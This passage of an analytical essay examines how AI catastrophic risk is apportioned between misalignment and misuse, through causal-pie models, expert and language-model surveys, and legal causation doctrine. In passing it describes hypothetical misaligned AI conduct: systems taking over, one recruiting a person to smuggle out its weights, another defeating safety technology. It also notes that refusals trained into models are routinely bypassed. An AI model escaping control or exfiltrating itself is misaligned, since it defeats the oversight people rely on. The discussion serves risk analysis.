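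Computing power is a shared component only while dangerous systems need a lot of it. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if it took effect in 2025, but warned that further advances could weaken it. A halt on new training also cannot remove capabilities that existing models have.

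K also has many possible suppliers, so stopping one of them may achieve little, as in the example of the five developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

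Opponents of a halt can cite drawbacks that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A halt would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead, imposing losses on industry and investors, and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. It could also give authoritarian governments new powers, although Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous in this respect. Cappelen and colleagues add that advanced AI might protect humanity from other threats. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk governments tolerate from nuclear power. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the 10% figure, but someone who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller could reasonably consider the drawbacks too great.

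There may not be enough political support in any case. Cappelen and colleagues point out that each developer gains from continuing while everyone shares the danger, and that AI becomes harder to give up as people come to depend on it. They think an accident could persuade governments to act, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about 7 million, and neither has led to a general ban.

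A temporary halt does little to reduce long-run risk unless people use the time well. In the earlier model, takeovers and misuse together cause catastrophes at a constant rate of 5% a year. A 20-year halt would prevent every catastrophe in those 20 years, but if nothing else changed, the risk over a century would fall only from 99.3% to 98.2%. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades, so its value over a century would come largely from removing other slices.

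### Strengthening society's defenses

The 100% for weak defenses is less informative than it looks, because a catastrophe is almost by definition something society failed to stop or recover from. A component this broad, like "AI exists" or "environment" as a cause of cancer, is in every pie but doesn't suggest any particular action.

Different catastrophes may also require different defenses. Vaccines and quick software patches could limit what a malicious person achieves but might do little against a system more capable than all of humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has much more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because they assume society could not restrain a system powerful enough to take over. They think a gradual takeover is different because it would depend on how resilient institutions are and how much control people hand over.

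Suppose D is really two components, one for misuse and another for the pies that contain misalignment. Halving the first would prevent 250 catastrophes at q = 0.2 and 1,000 at q = 0.8, or 7% and 15% of the total. The same investment in defenses would prevent 50% if D were a single shared component. D is therefore a much more valuable target if the pies really share it.

Partial protection can also fail over time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safety method depends on people or technology that might fail, so small risks add up. An annual risk of 0.1% amounts to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But if the risk began at 1% a year and then fell by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because new capabilities would create periods when existing protections did not work.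 Their objection is serious if oversight has to work for millennia, but weaker if the period ends in 2100.

### When a fix helps to complete another pie

Aligning AI systems might make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base this argument on how current alignment techniques work in practice. They do not think it is true by definition, because a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter need not serve one group at the expense of another.

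Without any alignment, they argue, a malicious person would find it very hard to carry out a plan using AI, because the system would be too unpredictable. One common alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behavior. It makes models follow instructions more reliably. It also teaches them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can undo them. Developers, or anyone who has stolen a model's weights, could use the same technique to give the model harmful goals.

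Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that this is speculative and that they examine only a few techniques in a young field. A possible exception is a highly capable system that firmly aimed to resist misuse, which they think would probably succeed in most cases. They favor more research on robustness (keeping a system's behavior reliable even when someone tries to manipulate it) and on ways to control systems that may be misaligned, but they do not recommend giving up on alignment.

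In the worked example, the side effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefit. Suppose that removing misalignment raises the probability of failed safeguards from q to s. The number of catastrophes would then change from 2,500 + 5,000 × q to 5,000 × s, which is an increase only if s is greater than q + 0.5. If q is 0.2, safeguards would have to go from failing in 20% of futures to failing in more than 70%. If q is 0.5 or more, the side effect cannot outweigh the benefit, because s cannot exceed 1. A smaller side effect would still reduce the benefit of alignment, which matters when comparing it with other investments.

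Removing a shared component completely would avoid this problem, since every pie includes it, but reducing it partly would not. Suppose that strong defenses in half of the futures made developers complacent in all of them, and q rose from 0.2 to 0.8. There would then be 3,250 catastrophes, only 7% fewer than the original 3,500. Cappelen and colleagues expect this kind of reaction, because researchers tend to respond to safe systems by making more powerful ones.

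Cappelen and colleagues also describe how preventing a small disaster could lead to a larger one. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident would certainly do harm but might not lead to a ban. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban.

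Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that reduce either the risk of takeover or the risk of misuse without increasing the other. Their candidates include easing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, making companies liable for harm, and having computing providers verify their customers' identities. Whether to publish the weights of powerful models is a harder question. Publishing them makes the models harder to keep aligned and gives more people the chance to misuse them, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few organizations from controlling the technology.

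## What do expert surveys that divide up AI risk measure?

A government choosing between alignment research, safeguards against misuse and a halt on development might reasonably ask experts which danger is largest. Several surveys that seem to answer this used very differently worded questions, and their results range from misuse being a negligible cause to it being one of the largest.

### Shares that must add up to 100%

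In August 2020, the organizers of an online survey wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and divide the probability between five explanations and "other scenarios":

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally makes many AI systems seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
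- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- AI makes a war between people more likely or more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Each person's shares had to add up to 100%, but these medians add up to at most 82.5%, because the sum of the medians need not equal the median of the sums. For the same reason, the median total for the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned systems, was 50%, while their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

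Opinions may have changed a good deal since 2020, but the survey shows that making shares add up to 100% requires rules for catastrophes that fit more than one description. Its definition of misuse excluded any misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. If competition over AI led to a war and one side released a pathogen designed with AI, the catastrophe would count as "war", even though someone had deliberately used AI to cause it. The war and the misuse could both be slices of the same causal pie. This rule partly explains the low figure for misuse.

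The organizers later acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly exclusive. There was also some doubt about the total that respondents were dividing. The organizers defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this definition would include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The organizers replied that they had meant to include such cases but could not tell whether respondents had understood this.

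### How far labels can move the result

In the worked example at q = 0.2, labels alone can put misalignment's share of catastrophes anywhere from 14% to 86%. Suppose the same survey went to forecasters who all accept that example:

| Where the forecaster puts the 2,500 mixed catastrophes | Misalignment | Misuse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All under misuse | 14% | 86% | |
| Half under each | 50% | 50% | |
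| All under misalignment | 86% | 14% | |
| In a category of their own | 14% | 14% | 71% |

(The last row does not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The excess fraction is 71% for misalignment and also 71% for misuse, but none of the rows gives these fractions. The 71% in the last row is the share of catastrophes with both causes present, and it equals the excess fractions only because the example is symmetrical.

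Suppose half of the forecasters used the first rule and half used the third. They would agree about all 10,000 futures and disagree only about what to call them, but their answers would average 50% for each cause, and they would appear to disagree deeply about AI.

The main finding of the 2020 survey was that researchers disagreed considerably. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. Much of this disagreement was probably real. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). But we cannot tell from the answers how much of the spread came from different expectations and how much from different ways of sorting the same events.

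### Naming one primary cause

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. Each model estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, then had to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories. The prompt included a note that the causes can interact, but allowed only one choice.

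"Rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI systems, accounted for 88% of the models' answers. An AI race accounted for 10%, organizational failures for 1% and malicious use for almost none.

The 88% is a share of answers, not a share of risk. Suppose 88% of a panel of human experts chose rogue AI. Each of them would only need to think it more likely than each of the other three causes, so they might give it a probability just above 25%. The panel's average probability for rogue AI could then be as low as 22%. It could also be as high as 94%, if everyone who chose rogue AI was certain of it and the rest thought it almost as likely as their own choice.

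The same effect can remove a major cause from the results. Suppose every forecaster accepts the worked example at q = 0.2 and would classify 55% of the mixed catastrophes as misalignment and 45% as misuse. Misalignment would then be the primary cause of 54% of all catastrophes. If asked for the most likely primary cause, every forecaster would choose misalignment. Misalignment would get 100% of the answers and misuse 0%, even though removing malicious actors would prevent 71% of the catastrophes.

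The four categories can also describe different parts of the same sequence of events. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights. This case could fit three of Kauk's definitions: rogue AI, which covers deceptive systems; organizational failures, which include the theft of AI systems by malicious actors; and malicious use, which includes deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents.

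An AI race is a structural cause, so a respondent might treat it as background and never choose it as the primary cause. But if competition between developers raised q from 0.2 to 0.5 in the worked example, its excess fraction would be 30%. All the extra catastrophes would also involve a misaligned system, a malicious actor or both.

Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, which is another reason not to treat the 88% as the verdict of 241 experts. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of experts and perhaps this question. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appear in 18% of the models' explanations. Companies also use similar methods to shape how their models answer, and many of the models come from the same developer.

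The estimates of total risk fit this explanation. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 human AI researchers who answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk warns that language models may give people the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans. Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, and in 28% of these sets of five answers, the primary cause varied.

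### Separate probabilities that overlap

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about.

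For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might result over the next five years. The research group MIT FutureTech reproduces the exact question, which was how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" the risk. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that it also included intangible harms on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

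The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for six of the risks. The middle column applies if companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and the last column applies if they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
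| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The probabilities in the middle column add up to 107%. Twelve other risks each had a probability of at least 10%, and the remaining six each had more than 5%, so the total for all 24 is above 250%.

This is not a mistake, because experts divide the 100 points among the levels of harm from each risk, not among the 24 risks. An expert who gives 20 points to catastrophic harm from cyberattacks can also give 20 to catastrophic harm from misalignment, since both catastrophes could happen, or cyberattacks and misalignment could together cause one.

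If one forecaster held all these beliefs, the total would be the number of listed risks they expected, on average, to lead to catastrophic harm by 2030, which is more than two and a half. It is not the chance of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk, if the other catastrophes happened only when that one did, and at least 93% if the 24 risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues point out that they did not ask for this combined probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

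The percentages are not shares of AI risk either, and dividing each by the total would not turn them into shares. In the worked example, the chance of a catastrophe is 35% at q = 0.2. Suppose a survey asked separately for the chance of a catastrophe from each cause, and forecasters counted every catastrophe in which that cause was part of a completed pie. They would answer 35% for dangerous capabilities, 35% for weak defenses, 30% for misalignment and 30% for malicious actors, a total of 130%. Dividing by that total would give misalignment a share of 23%, although removing it would prevent 71% of catastrophes. Adding another shared component to the list would lower misalignment's share further, even though the risk would be unchanged.

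The Delphi study's list similarly mixes component causes with whole routes to harm. By its definition, dangerous capabilities can cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The two highest figures in the table may therefore refer to many of the same catastrophes. The paper's supplement describes the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with these definitions.

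Comparing the two columns comes closer to answering a "what if?" question. Pragmatic measures would reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from about 17% to 9%, or by almost half, and the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half. But these are the effects of a whole package of measures on each risk, not the effect of removing one cause on the total risk. Saeri and colleagues described the package briefly and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

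The figures may also be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than others, and each rated the risks in their own field, where their concern may be greatest. The number of experts with relevant knowledge ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a difference between the ratings of two risks can reflect who rated them.

The study also asked all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Because each expert could choose up to three risks, the percentages can add up to as much as 300%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this ranking but twentieth by expected severity.

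The three surveys give very different impressions of misalignment and misuse:

| Survey | What the percentage measures | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2020 | Share of existential catastrophes due to AI (median) | 50% | 10% to 12.5% |
| Kauk | Share of answers naming it as the primary cause | 88% | almost 0% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | about 17% | 21% |

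(The misuse figure in the last row is for weapons and cyberattacks.)

The surveys differ in how they define catastrophe and in who responded, as well as in format. A cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage by 2030 without coming close to ending human control over the future, so misuse could be the greater danger by one definition and the lesser by another. Because of these differences, we can't conclude from the table that opinion has shifted from misalignment to misuse, or that language models and human experts disagree about which matters more.

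### AI's share of all catastrophes

Another approach is to ask for the risk from AI and the risk from all causes, then divide the first by the second. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this for global catastrophes. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026. The survey defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts considered one scenario in which AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and another in which it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

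| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | about 7% (inferred) | 15% |
| AI's share of catastrophic risk | about 30% | 67% |

The Institute's article does not give a figure for catastrophes from any cause under slow progress. The 7% comes from dividing 2% by 30%. It is only a rough guide because the Institute calculated AI's share for each expert and then took the median, which need not equal the ratio of the other two medians.

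The ratio of the medians can be far from the median of the experts' own shares. Suppose one expert puts AI-related risk at 2% and total risk at 15%, a second says 10% and 50%, and a third says 12% and 13%. The medians are 10% and 15%, as in the real survey under rapid progress, and their ratio is 67%. But the experts' own shares are 13%, 20% and 92%, so the median share is 20%. In the real survey, the two methods happened to agree under rapid progress, but they may not have under slow progress.

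The 67% is the share of catastrophic risk that is AI-related. As with Ord's figures, this is not the excess fraction for AI, because something else might have caused a catastrophe anyway, and because AI might prevent some catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development. If the total risk were 15% with AI and 8% without it, the excess fraction would be 47%.

The survey does allow a rough estimate of the excess fraction for *rapid progress*, because it asked about a world without rapid progress. Total risk is 15% under rapid progress. If it is 7% under slow progress, then rapid progress accounts for (15 − 7)/15, or 53%, of the total. For AI-related risk alone, the fraction is (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. The 53% is sensitive to the 7% figure, which is inferred. If total risk under slow progress were 5%, the fraction would be 67%, and if it were 10%, 33%.

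Both calculations assume that the two scenarios differ only in the speed of progress and its effects. Experts who imagine slow progress may also imagine stricter governments or calmer relations between countries, which could themselves lower the risk. But the forecasters' written explanations support a causal interpretation. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which in the worked example would make weak defenses more likely.

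The experts' explanations also show that their answers depend partly on how they label catastrophes. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Those who gave it a lower share treated dangers from outside AI as substantial in their own right. If an AI system raised a false alarm that started a nuclear war, one expert might call the war AI-related, while another might count it as a nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute makes this harder to resolve by describing the catastrophes as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others.

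The same survey asked about smaller disasters, which again seem to have different causes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often cited cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as likely causes, and less often cited deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Ordinary errors are therefore prominent among the expected causes of these smaller disasters, whereas the models in Kauk's study almost never attributed extinction or permanent disempowerment to organizational failures, the closest category.

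### Asking where resources should go

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The published results do not divide this risk by cause or scenario.

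The surveys include opinions on where people working to reduce existential risk should put more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average rating was +0.78 for scenarios in which people use AI to seize power and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI.

Someone could think misalignment is the greatest danger and still favor other work that receives less attention, so these leaders' preferences don't show that they now consider it the smaller danger. One respondent said their ratings mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. The slight preference for less work on misalignment also came almost entirely from people who expected highly capable AI after 2032.

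Respondents may also have understood the question in different ways. A commenter suspected that some had assumed a fixed budget, while others had asked for more of everything. The answers can help someone decide where to give the next grant, but they cannot be converted into shares of risk.

### A better question

Any claim about shares has to specify the outcome, the period and what replaces the cause. Before using a percentage from one of these surveys, a reader should also check:

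- whether the answers had to add up to 100% and, if so, where mixed cases went
- whether the percentage is a share of the risk, a share of the respondents or the probability of an event
- whether it covers every catastrophe a cause would contribute to or only those that removing the cause would prevent

- whether the same people rated every risk, and whether they judged independently

A survey designed to find out how much misalignment and misuse matter could ask each person for four probabilities. Someone who believed the worked example would answer as follows:

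| How likely is an AI catastrophe this century... | q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| as things stand? | 35% | 65% |
| if no highly capable system were misaligned? | 10% | 40% |
| if nobody tried to use AI to cause a catastrophe? | 10% | 40% |
| if both of these were true? | 0% | 0% |

The last three questions should add that everything else stays as the respondent now expects.

The first three answers give the excess fractions, and the fourth shows how the causes combine. In both columns, the separate reductions add up to 50 percentage points. At q = 0.2, removing both causes lowers the risk by only 35 points, which suggests that many catastrophes need both. At q = 0.8, removing both lowers it by 65 points, which suggests that many catastrophes would still happen if only one cause were removed. A survey that forced the shares to add up to 100% could report "50% misalignment, 50% misuse"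 in both cases.

The researchers should calculate each person's fractions before averaging them, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its ratios, and publish the individual answers. They could also ask how often misalignment would help cause a catastrophe, and question any answer lower than the same person's excess fraction.

This format would be impractical for a long list of causes. With 24 risks, asking about the removal of each one and each pair would take 301 questions, including one about the world as it is. Asking about every combination would take nearly 17 million. Saeri and colleagues were already worried about the burden on their experts, and they avoided describing future policies in detail because that might have steered answers. A survey of this kind would therefore have to focus on two or three causes and describe their removal precisely enough that respondents imagined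 the same change, without suggesting how much difference it would make.

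## How does the law assign responsibility when several causes combine?

When several people's actions are slices of the same causal pie, a court hearing a claim for damages still has to decide who pays for the loss, whereas experts answering a survey about AI risk can let causes overlap. Lawyers have therefore developed rules for causes that combine, and some already apply to harm done with AI.

### Two fires and one house

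Courts normally begin with the but-for test. Lord Phillips explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) that, in English law, people who sue over an injury must show that they would probably not have suffered it but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. The test applies the comparison behind the excess fraction to a single case.

The but-for test works when each cause was necessary for the harm. If one person spills gasoline, another drops a match in it and a house burns down, the house would have survived if either person had not acted, so both acts are causes.

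The but-for test fails when two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. Each person can say that the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway, so under the test neither caused the loss and the owner gets nothing. If only one of them had started a fire, the owner could have recovered the full value of the house.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better test in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in articles from 1985 and 1988 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* notes that Wright also built on the work of Mackie, whose INUS condition is closely related.

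Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were all present and were together sufficient for the harm. It has to be necessary to the set, but not to the outcome. For the first fire, the steps are:

1. Choose conditions that were present and sufficient to burn the house down, such as the first fire, wooden walls, a wind blowing toward the house and nobody to put the fire out.
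2. Remove the first fire from that set.
3. Check whether the remaining conditions would still have burned the house down. They would not, so the first fire was a cause.

The second fire is not in the set, so its presence doesn't stop the first fire from being a cause. Swapping the two fires in the same argument shows that the second was a cause too.

The NESS test also helps when many small contributions add up. Suppose it takes three barrels of a chemical to kill the fish in a lake, and three factories dump one barrel each. All three pass the but-for test. If a fourth factory also dumps a barrel, all four fail it, because the other three barrels would still have killed the fish. Under the NESS test, factory 1 was a cause because factories 1, 2 and 3 form a sufficient set that would be insufficient without it. Each of the four factories belongs to such a set, so all four were causes.

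### Pre-emption and circularity

One objection to the NESS test concerns pre-emption. Suppose someone drinks poisoned tea, but an attacker shoots them dead before the poison takes effect. A lethal dose and the lack of an antidote look like a sufficient set of conditions for death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright replies that this set was incomplete because the victim also had to be alive when the poison would have taken effect. The set that included the shot was complete, so only the shot was a cause. Poole made a similar objection to the liver cancer example.

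The other objection is that the test is circular. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) distinguishes "lawful sufficiency" from "causal sufficiency". If a set of conditions only has to guarantee the outcome under the laws of nature, the Manchester hooters could again count as a cause of Londoners going home. If the set has to *cause* the outcome, the test uses causation to explain what a cause is.

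Wright accepts that the sufficiency must be causal. A set qualifies only if it meets every condition of a causal law, which runs from conditions to their consequences. People learn such laws from observation and experiment before a case reaches court. This should satisfy a judge, who already knows that fire burns wood and needs only a way to apply that knowledge when there are two fires, though it won't satisfy a philosopher who wants a definition of causation. Fumerton and Kress themselves thought that none of Wright's earlier critics had undermined the central thrust of the theory.

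### Being a cause and having to pay

The NESS test identifies many causes. For example, the company that made the chemical and the drivers who delivered it may also have been necessary to the death of the fish. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) therefore separates causation from legal responsibility and from ultimate liability.

Whether someone was a cause is a question of fact, but legal responsibility also depends on such things as whether they owed the victim a duty of care, whether they were careless and how closely the harm was connected to their wrongdoing. How to divide the cost among the people responsible is a separate question. A driver who delivered the chemical without knowing its purpose might be a cause and owe nothing, while a factory that dumped one of the four barrels might owe the full value of the fish.

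The factory could owe that much because of joint and several liability, under which the victim can claim the whole loss from any one of the people responsible. Lord Scott gave an example in the House of Lords case *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim full compensation from either driver.

The rule applies when nobody can divide the harm itself. Lord Devlin, another English judge, imagined four men who each hit the same person. The victim goes to the hospital with shock and loses a month's wages. Each man is liable for the whole month's wages. If each man had caused a separate injury, he would be liable only for that injury.

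A defendant who pays in full can usually recover part of the money from the others, and courts often divide the total according to each defendant's fault. If one of them is bankrupt or has disappeared, the others bear that share. Under several liability, the alternative, each defendant owes only their own share, and the victim bears any share a defendant cannot pay.

Lord Hoffmann defended joint and several liability by arguing that people who caused harm should not owe less just because someone else also caused it. Under this rule, if a court found that an AI company was one of the causes of a harm, the company could not use its 9% share of the risk to reduce what it owed a victim.

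### Asbestos and missing proof

A harder problem arises when nobody knows which causal pie was complete. Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos, typically appearing 30 years or more after exposure. Many victims worked with asbestos for several employers. When the British courts first considered the problem, medical experts could not say whether one fiber, a few or many had caused the disease, or which employer's asbestos the fibers came from. Victims therefore could not pass the but-for test against any employer, even when all their employers had broken the law.

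*Causation in personal injury after (and before) Sienkiewicz* (2018) argues that the NESS test suits such cases better. That would be true if fibers from several employers had acted together. But if one fiber was enough, only one employer's asbestos belonged to a complete set of causes, and no test of causation could identify that employer.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made an exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002. Mesothelioma victims could claim against any employer that had wrongfully exposed them to asbestos and materially increased their risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought leaving victims with nothing would be much more unjust. Without the exception, an employer could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom earlier employers had exposed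 to too much asbestos.

In *Barker*, the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Vernon Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, about six months at another and at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent and had no known insurer. The lower courts had held the second liable for the whole loss, less 20% because Barker had not taken reasonable care while self-employed.

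Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the employers were liable for creating a risk, and that a risk can be divided even if a disease cannot. For example, someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys a single ticket. He thought it fair to make people pay in full for harm they had caused, but unfair if they only might have caused it.

The choice of rule mattered a great deal in Patterson's case, which the court decided at the same time. Two insolvent employers accounted for 83.22% of the time he had worked with asbestos, and two solvent employers accounted for the rest in roughly equal parts. The table assumes a loss of £100,000.

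| Rule | Each solvent employer pays | Patterson's family receives |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | about £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Shares based on time exposed | about £8,400 | about £16,800 |

Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma later in 2006 so that solvent employers and their insurers, rather than victims, would cover the damages owed by insolvent employers. It did not dispute that risk is divisible.

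### Why legal shares add up to 100%

In *Barker*, Lord Scott said that if each period of exposure were given a percentage of the risk, the percentages would total 100% once the victim had the disease. A court that divides a loss this way is allocating a fixed sum of money, and the victim bears whatever nobody else pays, whereas attributable fractions don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Each of the five AI developers had an excess fraction of 9%, for a total of 43%. If their systems caused a disaster and a court divided the loss by risk, as in *Barker*, each would pay 20%, because all five had created the same risk. That 20% would be an equal share of a loss to which no single developer made much difference, and not a better measure of causation than the excess fraction.

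When the attributable fractions add up to more than 100%, someone has to decide who pays for the cases counted under more than one cause. Greenland and Robins suggest dividing the cases into those due only to the first cause, those due only to the second and those due to both. Each party would then pay for the cases due to its cause alone, plus an agreed proportion of the joint cases.

The 35 lung cancer cases among smokers who worked with asbestos included 9 due to smoking only, 4 due to asbestos only, 21 joint cases and 1 background case. If nobody can tell the cases apart and each patient has lost £100,000, the payments per patient would be:

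| Asbestos company's proportion of the joint cases | Asbestos company pays | Tobacco company pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £11,400 | £85,700 | £2,900 |
| Half | £41,400 | £55,700 | £2,900 |
| All | £71,400 | £25,700 | £2,900 |

Each company could have to pay at most its attributable fraction of the loss. Epidemiologists can estimate the number of joint cases, but Greenland and Robins say that dividing them is a legal problem, not a scientific one. Both causes were necessary in every joint case, but that doesn't mean the companies should split the cost equally. In 1988, when Greenland and Robins were writing, courts usually made the asbestos company pay for everything.

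*Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* (2026) lists Shapley values as one way to divide an occupational disease among its causes. In this example, they would split the joint cases equally, as in the middle row. A court might have grounds for an unequal split if, for instance, one company had hidden the danger and the other had warned people about it.

### When the risk has doubled

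Some courts use epidemiology to decide whether an exposure caused a particular person's disease. If the relative risk is above 2, more than half of the cases among exposed people are excess cases, and a judge may conclude that the exposure "more likely than not" caused the person's disease. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 American ruling that applied this rule to people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination.

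The rule treats an excess fraction as the probability of causation. But *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. The probability that an exposure caused a randomly chosen case is therefore the etiologic fraction.

In Greenland and Robins's example, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation developed leukemia within 20 years, and 18 of them would have developed it in that time without the radiation. The relative risk is 24/18, or 1.33, so all 24 would lose in court. But if the radiation made every case occur five years early, it harmed all of them. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal to pay every exposed patient the attributable fraction of a full award, here 25%. The total would equal six full awards, which is the right amount if the radiation harmed six soldiers but far too little if it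 harmed all 24.

Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complains that expert witnesses make this mistake so often that it has entered judicial precedents and legislation. *Epidemiological evidence in law* explains the error in a comment on a South Korean ruling about smokers with lung cancer. If the data are sound and the patient is typical, a relative risk above 2 shows that the exposure was probably a cause, but a lower figure does not show that it probably wasn't.

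The soldiers should not necessarily win, because they have to prove their case, and a relative risk of 1.33 on its own proves only that the probability that radiation caused their leukemia is at least 25%. A judge could fairly say they had not shown enough, but would be wrong to say that the radiation probably did not cause their leukemia.

In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips was cautious about the rule, calling a relative risk of just over 2 a "tenuous" basis for finding causation because the margin is small and the data may be unreliable. He also saw no place for the rule when two causes act together, as asbestos and smoking can. In his view, anyone who wrongfully contributed to an indivisible disease such as lung cancer is liable for all of it.

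*Sienkiewicz* concerned Enid Costello, who died of mesothelioma after working in a factory that contained small amounts of asbestos. The trial judge found that the factory had raised Costello's risk from 24 to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%, and dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. The UK Supreme Court instead applied the *Fairchild* exception, which made the employer liable for the full loss even though the excess fraction was only about 15%.

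Under a doubling rule, all five AI developers would escape liability if investigators could not tell whose system had caused a disaster, even though together they had created the whole risk. Each developer raises the total risk only from 76.0% to 83.2%, a relative risk of 1.09, which is well short of doubling.

### A defective AI system and a criminal

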